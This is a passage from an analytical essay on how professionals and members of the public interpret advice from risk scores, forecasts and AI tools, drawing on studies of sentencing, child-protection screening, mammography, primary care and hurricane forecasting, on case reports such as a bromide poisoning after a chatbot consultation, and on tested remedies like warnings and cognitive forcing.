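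Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants just below the risk-score cut-off, whom the tool recommended keeping out of jail or prison, with defendants just above it, who got no such recommendation. Those with the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges clearly paid attention to the recommendation, but they followed it for only 44% of the people it covered. They also spared 16% of the people it did not cover from jail or prison. Overall, the share of nonviolent offenders behind bars stayed the same, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

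Judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to spare defendants under 23 than older defendants with the same score and the same recommended sentence. If they had misunderstood the score, they would probably have misunderstood it for defendants of every age. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so it counts heavily against a defendant in the score, but courts have long treated it as a reason for mercy. Stevenson and Doleac conclude that judges were pursuing a different goal from the score's designers.

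This is the most likely explanation, though a judge might also wrongly expect a young offender to grow out of crime within the three years the score covers. The study did not measure judges' beliefs, but it did test whether they departed from the score because they knew more about the risk. Stevenson and Doleac built their own risk estimate from a wider set of facts, and it did not predict when judges would depart from the official score.

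Judges were about three percentage points less likely to spare high-scoring Black defendants than white defendants with similar scores and recommended sentences. In the courts where the tick made the most difference, Black defendants' chance of going to jail or prison rose by about four percentage points relative to white defendants'.

After judges began receiving the score, young defendants' chance of jail or prison rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants'. It would have risen by 15 points in a simulation where judges followed every recommendation. In the version of the study published five years later, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) calculate that strict adherence would have put fewer people behind bars overall but lengthened sentences for the young. Whether judges made the outcome worse by departing from the recommendations therefore depends on whether a 20-year-old deserves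 a lighter sentence than a 40-year-old who is less likely to reoffend.

After judges began to receive a separate score for sex offenders, these offenders' sentences became shorter on average, which the score's designers did not expect. The score could only raise the upper limit of the recommended sentence, by 50%, 100% or 300%, and low scores left the recommendation unchanged. But in total, sentences fell more for people with low scores than they rose for people with high ones.

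Misreading could explain this result. A judge who sees three empty boxes might conclude that the offender is less dangerous than she had assumed. But the score only ranks offenders against one another, so it gives her no reason to think that sex offenders as a group are safer than she believed. Stevenson and Doleac find this explanation unsatisfying because the score doesn't support the judge's conclusion, though she could still draw it by mistake. They also suggest that a low score protected judges from blame if the person reoffended, much as Albright proposed for bail recommendations in Kentucky. The sentencing records fit both explanations.

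Judges relied on the nonviolent score less over time, and the tick had its largest effect in the first two years. In a later survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, about half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always considered the score, while 38% relied mainly on their own experience. One judge said, "I also don't go to psychics." That comparison is unfair because the score did sort many defendants by risk, but even the researchers' best model explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended.

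### Call screeners with a faulty score

Staff at the child protection hotline in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 they began to see a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that a child will later be placed in care outside the home or be reported again. If the placement score is 18 or higher, a screener needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

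The software then developed a fault that researchers would not have been allowed to introduce for an experiment. Some database queries returned zeros instead of a family's history, so the screen showed the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores, compared them with what staff had seen and done up to December 2017, and found that most of the errors were small.

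| What the screen showed | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| 11–15, when the correct score was higher | almost 60% |
| 11–15, all other cases | about 30% |
| Approval needed to close the case | 66% |
| Approval needed to close the case, shown by mistake | 57% |

Screeners investigated many families whose risk the software had underestimated. They were less good at spotting overestimates. When an overestimate triggered the approval rule, they still investigated 57% of the time. Below the top band of scores, they investigated about as often when a score was too high as when the same score was correct.

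Screeners could have produced much the same figures without suspecting that any scores were faulty. Suppose a screener reads a family's records, puts the risk at 19 out of 20, sees a score of 13 on the screen and settles on 16. For another family, her estimate and the software's score are both 13, so she stays at 13. She is more likely to investigate the first family because she used her own evidence as well as the score.

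Screeners seem to have done more than average the displayed score with their own judgment. Among cases that should have triggered the approval rule, they investigated about the same share whether the displayed score was high or low. If they had been averaging, that share should have fallen as the displayed score fell. But very large errors were rare, so this finding rests on few cases.

Screeners could do this because they still had the call and the county's records, which held the correct history even when the score did not reflect it. They had also learned the job before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that later recruits might not do as well. The screen showed no reasons for a score, and the effect of adding them is hard to predict. A list of the family's history might have exposed the missing facts, or screeners might have relied on it and not opened the records.

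Follow-up visits supported the screeners' judgment. Among the families they investigated in the 11–15 band, social workers opened a case for more than half of those with underestimated scores and for 15% of the rest. Overall, the share of investigations that led to a new case rose from 18% before the score was introduced to 21% afterwards, though other things may also have changed over those years. The social workers' decisions suggest that following the displayed scores mechanically would have left some families without help, although they don't prove that a child was in danger.

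### Mammograms in Sweden

The clearest improvement came from breast screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report a randomised trial in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the trial, 53,043 women had screening with AI and 52,872 had standard screening (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*). The AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas on the image (Lund University).

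Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening. Both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026), so the extra detections did not come from calling back a larger share of healthy women. The remaining cancers were found between screenings, at rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without (HealthDay, 2026), a difference that could be due to chance.

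The rates imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the other, while about 82 and 93 appeared later. The AI group therefore had about 80 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer afterwards, so most of the extra cancers would not have become apparent before the next screening. Early treatment may save some of these women's lives, but some of the cancers might never have caused harm, and it is impossible to tell which are which from detection rates.

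The radiologists who read chest X-rays in the earlier experiment became no more accurate on average when they saw an AI's probabilities. The way the Swedish system delivered its advice may partly explain the contrast. It sent the riskier mammograms to two readers before anyone had interpreted them. A mark on an image is also easy to use, because the radiologist only has to look again at one spot. To use a probability, she has to combine it with her own estimate without counting the same evidence twice. The trial can't confirm this explanation, because it compared two whole ways of running a screening programme and did not test the marks separately. The diseases, software and readers also differed between the two studies.

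### Getting clinicians to respond in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training and a year's internship see most patients. In February 2024 it gave them AI Consult, a tool that used a language model to comment on a patient's notes when the clinician clicked a button. Penda's quality team checked 100 cases, rated 85 of the responses 4 or 5 out of 5, and found none unsafe. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits, and they often did not act on correct, practical advice.

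Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, tested a redesigned version, which ran on GPT-4o. It checked the notes automatically as the clinician moved from one part of the record to the next. A green tick meant no concerns, a yellow bell offered advice that the clinician could open or ignore, and a red warning blocked the screen until the clinician acknowledged it. The study covered 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians then looked for errors in the notes.

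| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11.3 |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

Judging from the figures, diagnostic errors fell from roughly 35% of visits to 29%. The effect grew once Penda began encouraging clinicians to use the tool.

Penda's account of the redesign shows how people can fail to use advice they understand. In early tests, the model checked the notes only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan, and retracting it in front of the patient was awkward. The software also showed too many red warnings about details missing from the patient's history. The comments were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have meant changing how the clinics took notes,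 so Penda relaxed the rule before clinicians learned to ignore red warnings altogether. Because of another fault, dismissing one warning triggered the next.

Over the study, the share of visits in which a clinician's first notes triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were improving their own practice. The clinicians may also have been learning to write notes that the software accepted. The physicians who judged errors relied on those same notes, so fuller notes could look like better care. This concern applies most to history-taking, which showed the largest improvement, and less to whether a clinician prescribed the wrong drug.

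In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Many people with minor illnesses recover whatever the clinician does, so a real reduction in errors might barely affect this measure. Staff of Penda and OpenAI wrote the study. They did not rate the errors themselves, but their involvement is a reason to want a trial by others.

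Clinicians could misread the colours. The green tick means the model found no concern in what the clinician had typed. If she takes it as confirmation of her diagnosis, she may stop looking for a symptom she never wrote down. Understanding the colours better would not have fixed the problems Penda described with the early versions, which gave advice too late, too often or only on request.

### Hurricane forecasts and the best model in hindsight

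The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. Its forecasters look at several models and then issue an official forecast of each storm's path and strength. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reported results for one of these models, from Google DeepMind. In the 2026 season up to September 6, it predicted storms' paths better than the official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days, and predicted their strength about as well as the official forecasts did.

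The forecasters could see the model's predicted paths and would have done better by copying them. This looks like under-reliance, and perhaps misreading. But it could also result from a sensible policy, because forecasters had to decide how much to trust each model before they knew how the season would turn out.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster has two models and no good reason to prefer either. Over the season, one has a typical error of 60 miles and the other 160. If their errors are independent and she averages the two forecasts, her typical error is 85 miles. If she had picked one model and stuck with it, she would have been as likely to end up with 160 miles as with 60, so averaging was the safer choice. In hindsight it looks like a mistake, because the better model's typical error was 30% smaller than hers.

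That defence weakens as the record grows. Once the forecaster knows how accurate the two models are, she should give the better one about 88% of the weight. Her typical error would then be 56 miles, slightly less than if she followed the better model alone, because the weaker model still offsets some of the better one's errors. If she kept splitting the weight evenly after the better model had several good seasons, she would be under-relying on it.

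How quickly she should shift is harder to judge, because a season has a limited number of storms and successive forecasts of one storm tend to be wrong in the same direction. A few months of data therefore contain less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. A model can also do well in one season because its weaknesses happened not to matter. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, November 2026) reports that the center now ranks DeepMind's model among its best tools, so its forecasters have evidently noticed the record. The gap in paths alone can't show whether they gave it too little weight.

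### What chatbot logs leave out

Hurricane forecasters find out within days where a storm went, but chatbot companies seldom learn what happened to the people their chatbots advised. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's Claude models for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. It found severe potential for this in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

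Such logs can reliably show little more than the potential for harm. Suppose a user asks whether her partner's behaviour is controlling, gets a confident yes, and asks for a message ending the relationship. If the log ends there, it doesn't show whether she sent the message unchanged, rewrote it, showed it to a friend who talked her out of it, or deleted it. Even if she comes back and says she sent it, the log can't show whether she would have left without the advice.

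Users who return are also unrepresentative. Someone whose decision went badly may come back to complain or may never open the app again, so a researcher who counts only reported outcomes could overestimate or underestimate the harm.

The text of a conversation is only weak evidence of how the user understood an answer. A follow-up question may show that the user mistook a guess for a fact, but most people who misunderstand an answer have no reason to ask about it. The bail trial could connect advice to later events because clerks withheld the advice at random and the courts recorded what people did next. A chatbot company could randomise how its model words an answer, but it would still need users to consent to being asked what they did, and to report it.

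### Where people improved on the system and where they did not

Some of these studies compare advised professionals with unadvised ones, some with the system alone, and some with both.

| Setting | Advised professionals compared with unadvised ones | Advised professionals compared with the system alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bail, Dane County | No detectable difference in outcomes | Fewer unnecessary demands for cash |
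| Nonviolent sentencing, Virginia | No detectable gain in safety or drop in incarceration | More people behind bars, but less severity towards the young |
| Child protection, Allegheny County | Slightly more investigations led to help | More families with underestimated risk investigated |
| Breast screening, Sweden | More cancers caught | Not tested |
| Primary care, Nairobi | Fewer errors | Not tested |
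| Hurricane paths, United States | Not tested | Less accurate in the 2026 season to early September |

People did better than the system where they had information it lacked. Allegheny's screeners had heard the call and could open the family's records. Dane County's commissioner had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard from lawyers about the defendant's job and family. Hurricane forecasters and their models use much the same observations of the atmosphere, so a forecaster has less to add unless she knows where a particular model tends to go wrong.

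Private knowledge improves a measured outcome only if the professional uses it to pursue that outcome. Virginia's judges also knew things about each defendant that the score didn't include, but they seem to have used some of that knowledge to decide who deserved mercy. Judged by reoffending alone, this is a loss, even if the public would approve of it.

Whether advice improved on unaided judgment depended largely on what the professional could still change. A radiologist who looks again at a marked spot can find a tumour, and a clinical officer who sees a warning before speaking to the patient can change the prescription. The Dane County commissioner could change only the terms of release, which made little difference to how most defendants behaved afterwards.

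## Case reports of misread advice

Trials can show how advice changes thousands of decisions on average, but they seldom record how any one person interpreted a message. A case report follows a single decision closely, sometimes including the words on the screen. The four cases here involve a man who poisoned himself after consulting a chatbot, a warship that shot down an airliner, a city flooded by a river, and a judge who consulted a risk score at sentencing.

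Only the poisoning case involves AI in today's sense, a language model that answers questions in prose. The risk score came from a statistical tool, which people often call AI in debates about the courts. The flood forecast came from government hydrologists. The warship's computers displayed data about aircraft, but the crew had to identify them, so the captain got his advice mostly from his sailors.

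### Sodium bromide for table salt

Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk (2025), in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, had no access to the patient's conversation with ChatGPT. They infer from the dates that he used version 3.5 or 4.0, both early versions of OpenAI's chatbot. Otherwise they rely on his account, which he gave in hospital as his psychosis improved. He told them he had read in ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride.

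A 60-year-old man who had studied nutrition in college read about the harm table salt (sodium chloride) can do, and was surprised to find advice only about cutting down on sodium. He decided to try cutting out chloride instead. He took a chatbot's answer to mean that he could replace salt with sodium bromide, so he bought some online and used it for three months.

He then went to an emergency department, convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, about 230 times the normal maximum of 7.3 mg. He spent three weeks in hospital and was well without medication two weeks after leaving.

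His doctors also got a misleading result. The hospital's chloride test can register bromide as chloride, and it gave a high reading although he had been avoiding chloride for months. But when the doctors subtracted his chloride and bicarbonate from his sodium, they got 141 − 126 − 36 = −21, and this figure is normally positive. They consulted poison control specialists and concluded that the test was probably detecting something other than chloride. The doctors could check the reading against a second measurement, which the patient could not do with the chatbot's answer.

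The evidence that bromide made him ill is strong, but it is much harder to tell whether he misread the chatbot, partly because one sentence in the medical report is ambiguous. According to the report, he had read that bromide can replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". The quoted words could be part of what he read or the doctors' own guess. Health Tech World's *Journal warns against using ChatGPT for health* treats them as something he had read. Whether he misread the chatbot depends partly on whether it gave him that qualification.

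| What may have happened | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| He asked a general chemistry question and got a list of substitutes | He took a chemical fact for dietary advice |
| The answer mentioned cleaning or another industrial use | He overlooked or dismissed a sign that it wasn't about food |
| He explained that he wanted to eat it, and the chatbot still suggested bromide | The advice was wrong, and he understood it as most people would |

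In the second case, he might have misread the advice in his own favor because he was keen to try the experiment. In the third, he would still have trusted the chatbot more than its record justified, but reading the advice more accurately would not have helped him.

Eichenberger and colleagues asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride. The answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. According to Futurism, the news site 404 Media put the same question to ChatGPT and also got sodium bromide without a warning, but with a request for more context. These tests make the first conversation plausible but don't rule out the third, because the question didn't mention food.

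Later accounts are more definite than the evidence allows. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* (2026) states that the chatbot suggested he swap one salt for the other. It also describes the doctors' test as one about removing chloride from the diet, which would make the chatbot's answer look much worse. Illingworth, in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (October 2026), put the man's question to four chatbots and reports that none made the same mistake. However, the man's exact question is unknown, so this test, like the doctors', relies on a reconstruction.

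Nobody knows what he would have done without ChatGPT. He already wanted to remove chloride from his diet, and he might have found bromide some other way or given up for lack of a substitute. *Bromine and Bromism* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), by a psychiatrist who had treated an earlier case, notes that people have also poisoned themselves with bromide from headache remedies, cola and Dead Sea salt. The psychiatrist adds that a man who distils his own water might already have had undiagnosed paranoid tendencies, though the medical report records no psychiatric history.

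### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian speedboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport the Iranian military also used. The ship's radar and computer system, Aegis, tracked the plane as it climbed and picked up its civilian transponder code. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) concluded that the ship's sensor data was accurate.

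The crew told Captain William Rogers that the plane was an Iranian F-14 fighter. In the half-minute before he decided to fire, they also told him it was descending. The ship had radioed repeated warnings and received no reply. Rogers ordered the crew to fire two missiles, which destroyed the plane and killed all 290 people aboard, as Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported.

The crew seem to have attached correct data to the wrong aircraft, perhaps twice. The system detected a military transponder signal. In the history *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), director of the US Navy's history office, thinks the signal most likely came from an F-14 on the ground at Bandar Abbas. An operator had aimed his equipment at the airport, and it did not automatically follow the airliner after take-off. He took the signal to be the airliner's.

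Cox also describes a mix-up over tracking numbers. The ship first labelled the airliner 4474. The computer then switched it to 4131, the number another American ship was using for the same plane, and gave 4474 to a US Navy jet descending towards its aircraft carrier. When Rogers asked about 4474, he heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. The airliner was climbing at about 360 knots. Like the pedestrians who misunderstood a 30% chance of rain, the crew misunderstood what a correct number referred to.

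The mix-up may not explain everything. The official investigation never reconciled the reports of a descent with the recorded data. The sailor who reported the descent testified that he did so more than once as the plane approached, and three others supported him, though perhaps not independently. The early public reports of the plane's speed, however, fit Cox's account. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first told the public that the plane was flying at more than 500 miles an hour. The investigation put its speed at 400 to 475. The Navy jet's 450 knots is about 518 miles an hour, so the early figure could have come from the wrong plane.

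The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence reports had warned of one around the 4 July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. Their misreading was accidental by the definitions used here, because they feared a fighter and presumably did not want to find one. But their expectations made this particular error more likely.

Crowe reviewed the investigation and doubted that the plane's altitude had been decisive. The plane was above 13,000 feet and nine miles away when the ship fired, and he thought a hostile aircraft could still have attacked from there. The plane had not answered the warnings and was heading straight for the ship, and Rogers had less than five minutes to decide. Crowe concluded that Rogers had acted reasonably and that Iran bore the main responsibility. Crowe had already told the public that the plane was diving, so he was hardly neutral. Cox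 reports that other officers blamed Rogers's aggressiveness, and notes that his ship had entered Iranian waters chasing the speedboats.

Commander David Carlson, on the nearby frigate USS Sides, was tracking the same plane. He saw that it was climbing and gave off no signals typical of an F-14, and he decided it was an airliner. His success shows that the climb was useful evidence, but Carlson was not in a gunfight, and Rogers might still have decided wrongly with the right altitude.

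Carlson kept his conclusion to himself because he assumed that the Vincennes, with its better radar, understood the situation better than he did. The ship did have better radar, but its crew had not understood what the equipment showed. Crowe suggested that the large screens in front of the captain show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, so that officers would not have to look back and forth between displays.

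### The Red River flood

For weeks before the Red River flooded Grand Forks, North Dakota, in April 1997, the US National Weather Service predicted a peak of 49 feet. Many people took this figure as the maximum and prepared for a flood of about that height. The river reached 54 feet, and the flood forced 50,000 people in Grand Forks and neighbouring East Grand Forks from their homes, according to MPR News' *Flood forecasting improves after 1997 disaster* (2007).

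The 49-foot figure assumed average precipitation for the rest of the season. A river should exceed such a forecast about half the time, so the figure was a poor guide to the worst that could happen.

Whether an official reads a forecast as a best estimate or a maximum can determine whether a city raises its dikes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the dikes hold back 52 feet of water and that forecasts like this one, of 49 feet, have a typical error of three feet. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, the chance of a crest above 52 feet is 16%. If raising the dikes costs $10 million and would prevent a loss of $1 billion, it is worthwhile whenever that chance is above 1%. An official who believes that 49 feet is the maximum puts the chance at zero and decides not to raise them.

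The Weather Service raised its forecast to 50 feet on 14 April, 52 on the 17th and 54 on the 18th. The National Academies found that none of these forecasts quantified the uncertainty, though some described it in general words. At a press conference, Weather Service headquarters warned of "more water than you've ever seen before". Even a resident who fully believed that warning could not tell from it whether to prepare for 50 feet or 55.

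An attentive reader might have taken the three increases in a row as a hint that even the latest figure was too low. If a forecast already uses everything its makers know, the next revision should be about as likely to go down as up, so three straight increases would happen by chance about one time in eight. By the third increase, though, there was little time left to act.

*Who decides?* (Pielke, 1999) examines how responsibility in the flood was divided between forecasters and the people who used their forecasts. Choosing a sensible height for the dikes required knowing how far past predictions had missed, what higher dikes would cost, and what a flood would destroy. The forecasters were best placed to know the size of past errors, and the city was best placed to know the rest. Because the forecasters published a single number, the city had to guess how far off it might be, and officials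 who planned around it accepted a risk they had not measured.

Most of the responsibility for the misunderstanding therefore seems to belong to the forecasters, who could have published the range of likely errors. Officials share some of it, because anyone planning flood defences can ask how wrong a forecast might be. Residents had the least chance to find out. *Caveant admonitus*, a later review of the disaster, also lists poorly communicated uncertainty among the reasons the warning system fell short. *An ethical analysis of hydrometeorological prediction and decision making* (Morss and Wahl, 2007) adds that people want certainty from forecasters even though it increases the risk of missing an event.

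The published forecasts show what the Weather Service predicted. The evidence about how people understood them is weaker, because much of it comes from people who already knew how high the river had risen. Someone who had understood the risk and gambled on a lower crest would also have had reason to blame the forecast. Even with a perfect explanation of the forecast, the city might not have had time to build its defences five feet higher.

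### State v. Loomis

A Wisconsin judge sentencing Eric Loomis had a background report that included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool for estimating the risk of reoffending. All three bar charts showed a high risk. The Wisconsin Supreme Court later explained that COMPAS compares information about a person with data on a similar group, and does not predict how likely that particular person is to reoffend. The background report described the scores as a way to find offenders who could benefit from help and to plan their supervision, and cautioned against using them to decide how severe a sentence should be.

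The judge considered the scores when deciding whether Loomis could live safely under supervision in the community. Loomis challenged the sentence, arguing that this use of the tool violated his right to due process. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS within limits, and found that the score had not determined the sentence because the judge had explained that other, independent factors supported it. The court also required future scores to come with written warnings. In a separate opinion in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Abrahamson agreed with the result and added that judges must put their reasoning about the tool on the record.

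It isn't clear that the judge misread the score. Whether a defendant can safely live in the community is close to a question about supervision, which the tool was meant to inform, but how long the defendant deserves to spend in prison is a separate question. A high score could be a reason for more treatment and closer supervision, but in a sentencing hearing it can easily be taken as a reason for more prison. A judge who took it that way would be giving the score a meaning that its instructions ruled out.

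A group's rate is still a reasonable starting estimate for one of its members, as with the sepsis alert. The mistake is to keep that estimate unchanged when there are other facts to consider.

The "independent" factors may overlap with the COMPAS estimate. COMPAS bases its estimate on an offender's background, which the judge can also see, so a judge could count the same record twice, as the radiologists did with the same X-ray. The Harvard Law Review comment *State v. Loomis* (2017) notes that neither the court nor the defendant knew how the tool worked, so a judge would have found it hard to correct for the overlap.

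People also took different messages from the ruling. Equivant, the company behind COMPAS, published *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* under a headline saying that the court had affirmed the tool's use in sentencing. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) emphasised that the scores would need warning labels. Both were accurate, and equivant quoted the court's conditions, but someone who saw only one headline would have learned only half of the decision.

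The court record includes the scores, the cautions and the judge's stated reasons. It can't show what the judge privately took "high risk" to mean, or what sentence Loomis would have received without the charts. A score can lengthen a sentence without determining it, but researchers have to compare many defendants to measure that effect, as they did in Virginia.

### What a case can establish

One case is enough to disprove a general claim. The crew of the Vincennes had accurate data and still reached the wrong conclusion, so accurate data does not guarantee a correct decision. A well-documented case can also show where a process went wrong. Crowe could see that a clearer display was worth considering without knowing how often crews misjudge altitude, because the change would be small compared with the loss of 290 lives.

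A case report can't show how common a problem is. The report of this poisoning would read the same whether ten people or ten million had asked a chatbot about replacing chloride. The number of published cases is not a reliable guide either, because journals publish unusual cases and newspapers repeat them, which makes a rare problem look common. But other cases may go unrecognised. This patient did not at first mention taking any supplements, and his doctors discovered the bromide largely because his blood test made no sense.

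Cases also get investigated because something went badly wrong. If the Red River had peaked at 47 feet, people who thought 49 was the maximum would have misread the forecast just as much, but nobody would have investigated. A collection of disasters will therefore make misreading look more dangerous than it usually is. Investigators who know the outcome may also give too much weight to whichever mistake seems to have caused it.

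The hardest thing to establish is what would have happened if people had understood the advice correctly or received none. Grand Forks would probably have been better prepared if everyone had known that 49 feet was only a best estimate. With no forecast, it might have built lower defences and started later.

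## Ways to reduce misreading, tested and legally required

Some remedies for misreading did little when researchers tested them, though they were as sensible as publishing a range of likely crests, which seems an obvious remedy after the Red River flood. Meanwhile, lawmakers have written rules that depend on people reading AI output correctly.

### Putting a number beside the words

If a system writes "very likely (60%)", the reader doesn't have to guess what number "very likely" stands for. In the earlier example, a reader took "very likely" to mean 85% and gave a treatment that wasn't worth giving. She would not have given it if she had seen the 60%. The number needs to be calibrated, though, and many language models' stated confidence is higher than their accuracy justifies.

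Readers also have to guess what a percentage refers to, as with the 30% chance of rain. They have less to guess with "About 1 in 7 patients with this alert develops sepsis during the stay", which specifies the group, the event and the period.

Even a clear accuracy figure may have little effect. Participants in the face experiment read how accurate the AI was and barely changed their view of it.

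### Telling people what to do, or where to look

An alert can recommend an action (an "action signal") or only point to a situation that needs attention (an "attention signal"). Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, at the business schools INSEAD and Wharton, compared the two in an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 titled masters. In some games, the AI showed players the best move at some critical moments. In others, it flagged the same kind of moment without suggesting a move, and in the rest it gave no help.

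Players did better with either signal than with none. Action signals, which showed the best move, improved the flagged move more than attention signals did. But after an action signal, players made more mistakes and took longer to decide on the moves that followed, when they had no advice. After an attention signal, their later moves improved too. One participant quoted in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* said, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating."

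The researchers blame reduced effort, which fits that remark. But a strong move can also lead to a position that the player would never have chosen and doesn't know how to handle. A prompt to think should help if the problem is reduced effort, but a player in an unfamiliar position needs to know the plan behind the move.

Attention signals, which indicate only that a good move exists, gave expert players over 70% of the benefit of action signals, which identify the move. Weaker players got a smaller share, as knowing that a good move exists is most useful to someone who can find it. Similarly, an experienced nurse may need only "check this patient now", while a newly qualified doctor may need to know which test to order.

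The chess AI was extremely accurate, so players had good reason to copy it. With a less accurate system, a wrong recommendation can lead directly to a wrong decision, while a wrong flag may only waste some time. A flag also gives readers no recommendation to misjudge, though they could still wrongly assume that an unflagged patient is safe.

### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested the simplest remedy, a warning of one or two sentences shown on screen before the task. Their participants, 175 students in one experiment and 198 and 243 online workers in two others, classified pictures of fictitious tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI labelled 60 samples and got ten wrong. Those ten were all the samples of one type, which had a 60–40 split between the two colours. Participants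 then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

The table shows how often participants misclassified the type of sample that the AI always got wrong.

| Experiment | Message before the task | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No accuracy information | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
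| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | AI can be biased and make errors | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | Same warning, but no AI at any stage | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that suppliers should emphasise an AI's error rate more than its accuracy. The averages support this, but the difference between the "80% correct" and "20% wrong" groups could easily be due to chance. The only clear difference was that the "20% wrong" group did better than the group given no information, and only in the second half of the AI phase.

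Participants also estimated how often the AI had been wrong. The average estimate was 27% in the "20% wrong" group and 35% in the "80% correct" group, although the two messages mean the same thing. Some people in the second group may have entered the accuracy figure by mistake. If one in six answered 80% and the rest averaged 25%, the group's average would be about 34%. The people given no accuracy information came closest to the true rate of 17%, with an average estimate of 22%, but they still followed the most bad advice.

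They could do so because an average error rate doesn't show which samples the AI gets wrong. This AI was wrong every time on one type of sample and never on the others. If anyone had known which type it was, a warning that named it would have been far more useful.

While the AI was on, the general warning cut errors by only 3 points in the third experiment, compared with 13 in the second. About 85% of the warned participants reported noticing mistakes, yet they followed the AI's wrong advice and made errors that people working alone rarely made. Vicente and Matute argue that the warning still protected people after the AI was turned off, because the warned group no longer differed significantly from the group that had never used it, while the unwarned group did. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the evidence for that protection is weak.

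Ignoring the AI also did almost no harm in these experiments, because people could do the task almost perfectly alone. A warning that made them ignore it altogether would therefore have looked like a complete success. In the earlier example, where a person is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, accepting wrong advice 10 percentage points less often adds 1.4 points to her accuracy, but accepting correct advice 10 points less often takes away 2.4, so a warning that reduces both equally makes her less accurate.

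### Making people think first

Software can also make people stop and think before they accept advice. Designers call this cognitive forcing and borrowed it from medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for the same purpose. Research on it usually starts from a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), the study found that in one-off decisions, withholding information, or making people commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, reduced over-reliance more reliably than explanations did. But *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

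Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 participants judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the AI's biasing effect, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who presumably need forcing most. In another study it cites, people relied less on wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they got no explanation, and least when they saw the complete solution. Nobody seems to have tested forcing against manipulative chatbots over a long conversation.

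Committing to an answer first can also make people harder to correct. In Berger and colleagues' data, people who had already answered mostly kept their answer, even when the AI was right. With the accuracies used above, forcing people to answer first breaks even if it prevents about 1.7 points of wrong acceptance for every point of correct acceptance it prevents. It makes most sense where people follow the AI too readily, and could do harm where they already ignore good advice.

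### Correcting a misreading in conversation

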